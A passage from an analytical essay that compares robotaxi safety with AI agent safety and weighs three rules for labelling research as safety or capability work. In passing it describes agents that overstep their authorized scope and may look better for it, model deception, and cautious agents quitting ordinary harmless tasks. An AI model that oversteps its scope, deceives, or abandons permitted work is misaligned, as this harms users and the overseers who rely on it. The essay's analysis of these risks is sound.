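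Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody gives a system important decisions until it has done well at less important ones, and that a system which took orders too literally would fail early. They consider deception an engineering problem and add that developers have the advantage of being able to examine a model's internals. The first argument works for agents that misbehave openly and often, but it is weaker for rare failures, since Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes despite behaving well in easy conditions.

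### Calling off a launch

Suppose a developer is about to release an agent, finds in its own tests that the agent doesn't reliably stay within its authorized scope, and calls off the launch.

Safety and launch seem to be linked for general-purpose AI agents, as they are for robotaxis. Few customers want an agent that does things they haven't allowed, so work that keeps it within its scope would prevent harm and also bring the release closer. When a review finds that a release isn't ready, the developer at least delays the launch, as Waymo says it does.

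The link is probably weaker for agents than for robotaxis, though. An agent that oversteps its instructions may finish more tasks, so the fault can make the product look better in a demonstration. A robotaxi that drives through cones doesn't benefit its passenger in that way for long. A regulator also took away Cruise's permits, while the developer in this example makes the decision itself, after tests that outsiders can't check. A competitor with the same test results might decide differently.

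Holding back a general-purpose model also protects people less than holding back a robotaxi does. A parked robotaxi can't hit anyone, but an unreleased model can still do damage if the developer's staff let it use tools connected to the outside world.

### Three rules for labeling the work

People deciding what counts as safety research could judge it by its topic, by its measured effect on harm and capability, or by whether companies would pay for it anyway. The answers differ, for example, for teaching Waymo's cars to stay out of closed freeway lanes and for telling agents to quit risky tasks.

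| Rule | Staying out of closed lanes | Telling agents to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Not safety, in the narrow usage that Critch criticized | Safety |
| Effect on harm relative to capability | Safety, unless access to freeways counts as a capability | Safety for most models, less clearly for GPT-4o |
| Would the market fund it anyway? | Yes, since California's ban | Partly |

Classifying work as safety or capability by its topic is quick and needs no measurements. But it labels a car that pulls over when unsure differently from an agent that quits when unsure, even though both use the same idea.

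Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest the second rule. Its result is clearest for quitting, where safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness hardly changed. For closed lanes, the result depends on whether regaining freeway service counts as a capability gain.

By the third rule, the label can change while the engineering stays the same. Before California barred Waymo from its freeways, the company could treat closed lanes as one problem among many, since nobody had been hurt. Now it loses money every day until it solves the problem. Instructions for when an agent should quit are very easy to write, but a seller might still leave them out if its customers complain more about an agent that gives up than about a rare mistake.

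For a charity or public agency with a research budget, the third rule is the most useful, but only once the work has been shown to reduce harm under the second. Otherwise it would favor useless projects that companies ignore for that reason. A grant for detecting closed lanes would mostly save Waymo money. Funding research on how often cautious agents quit ordinary, harmless tasks would answer a question that Bonagiri and colleagues left open, and the answer would help both companies that sell agents and people deciding whether to trust them.
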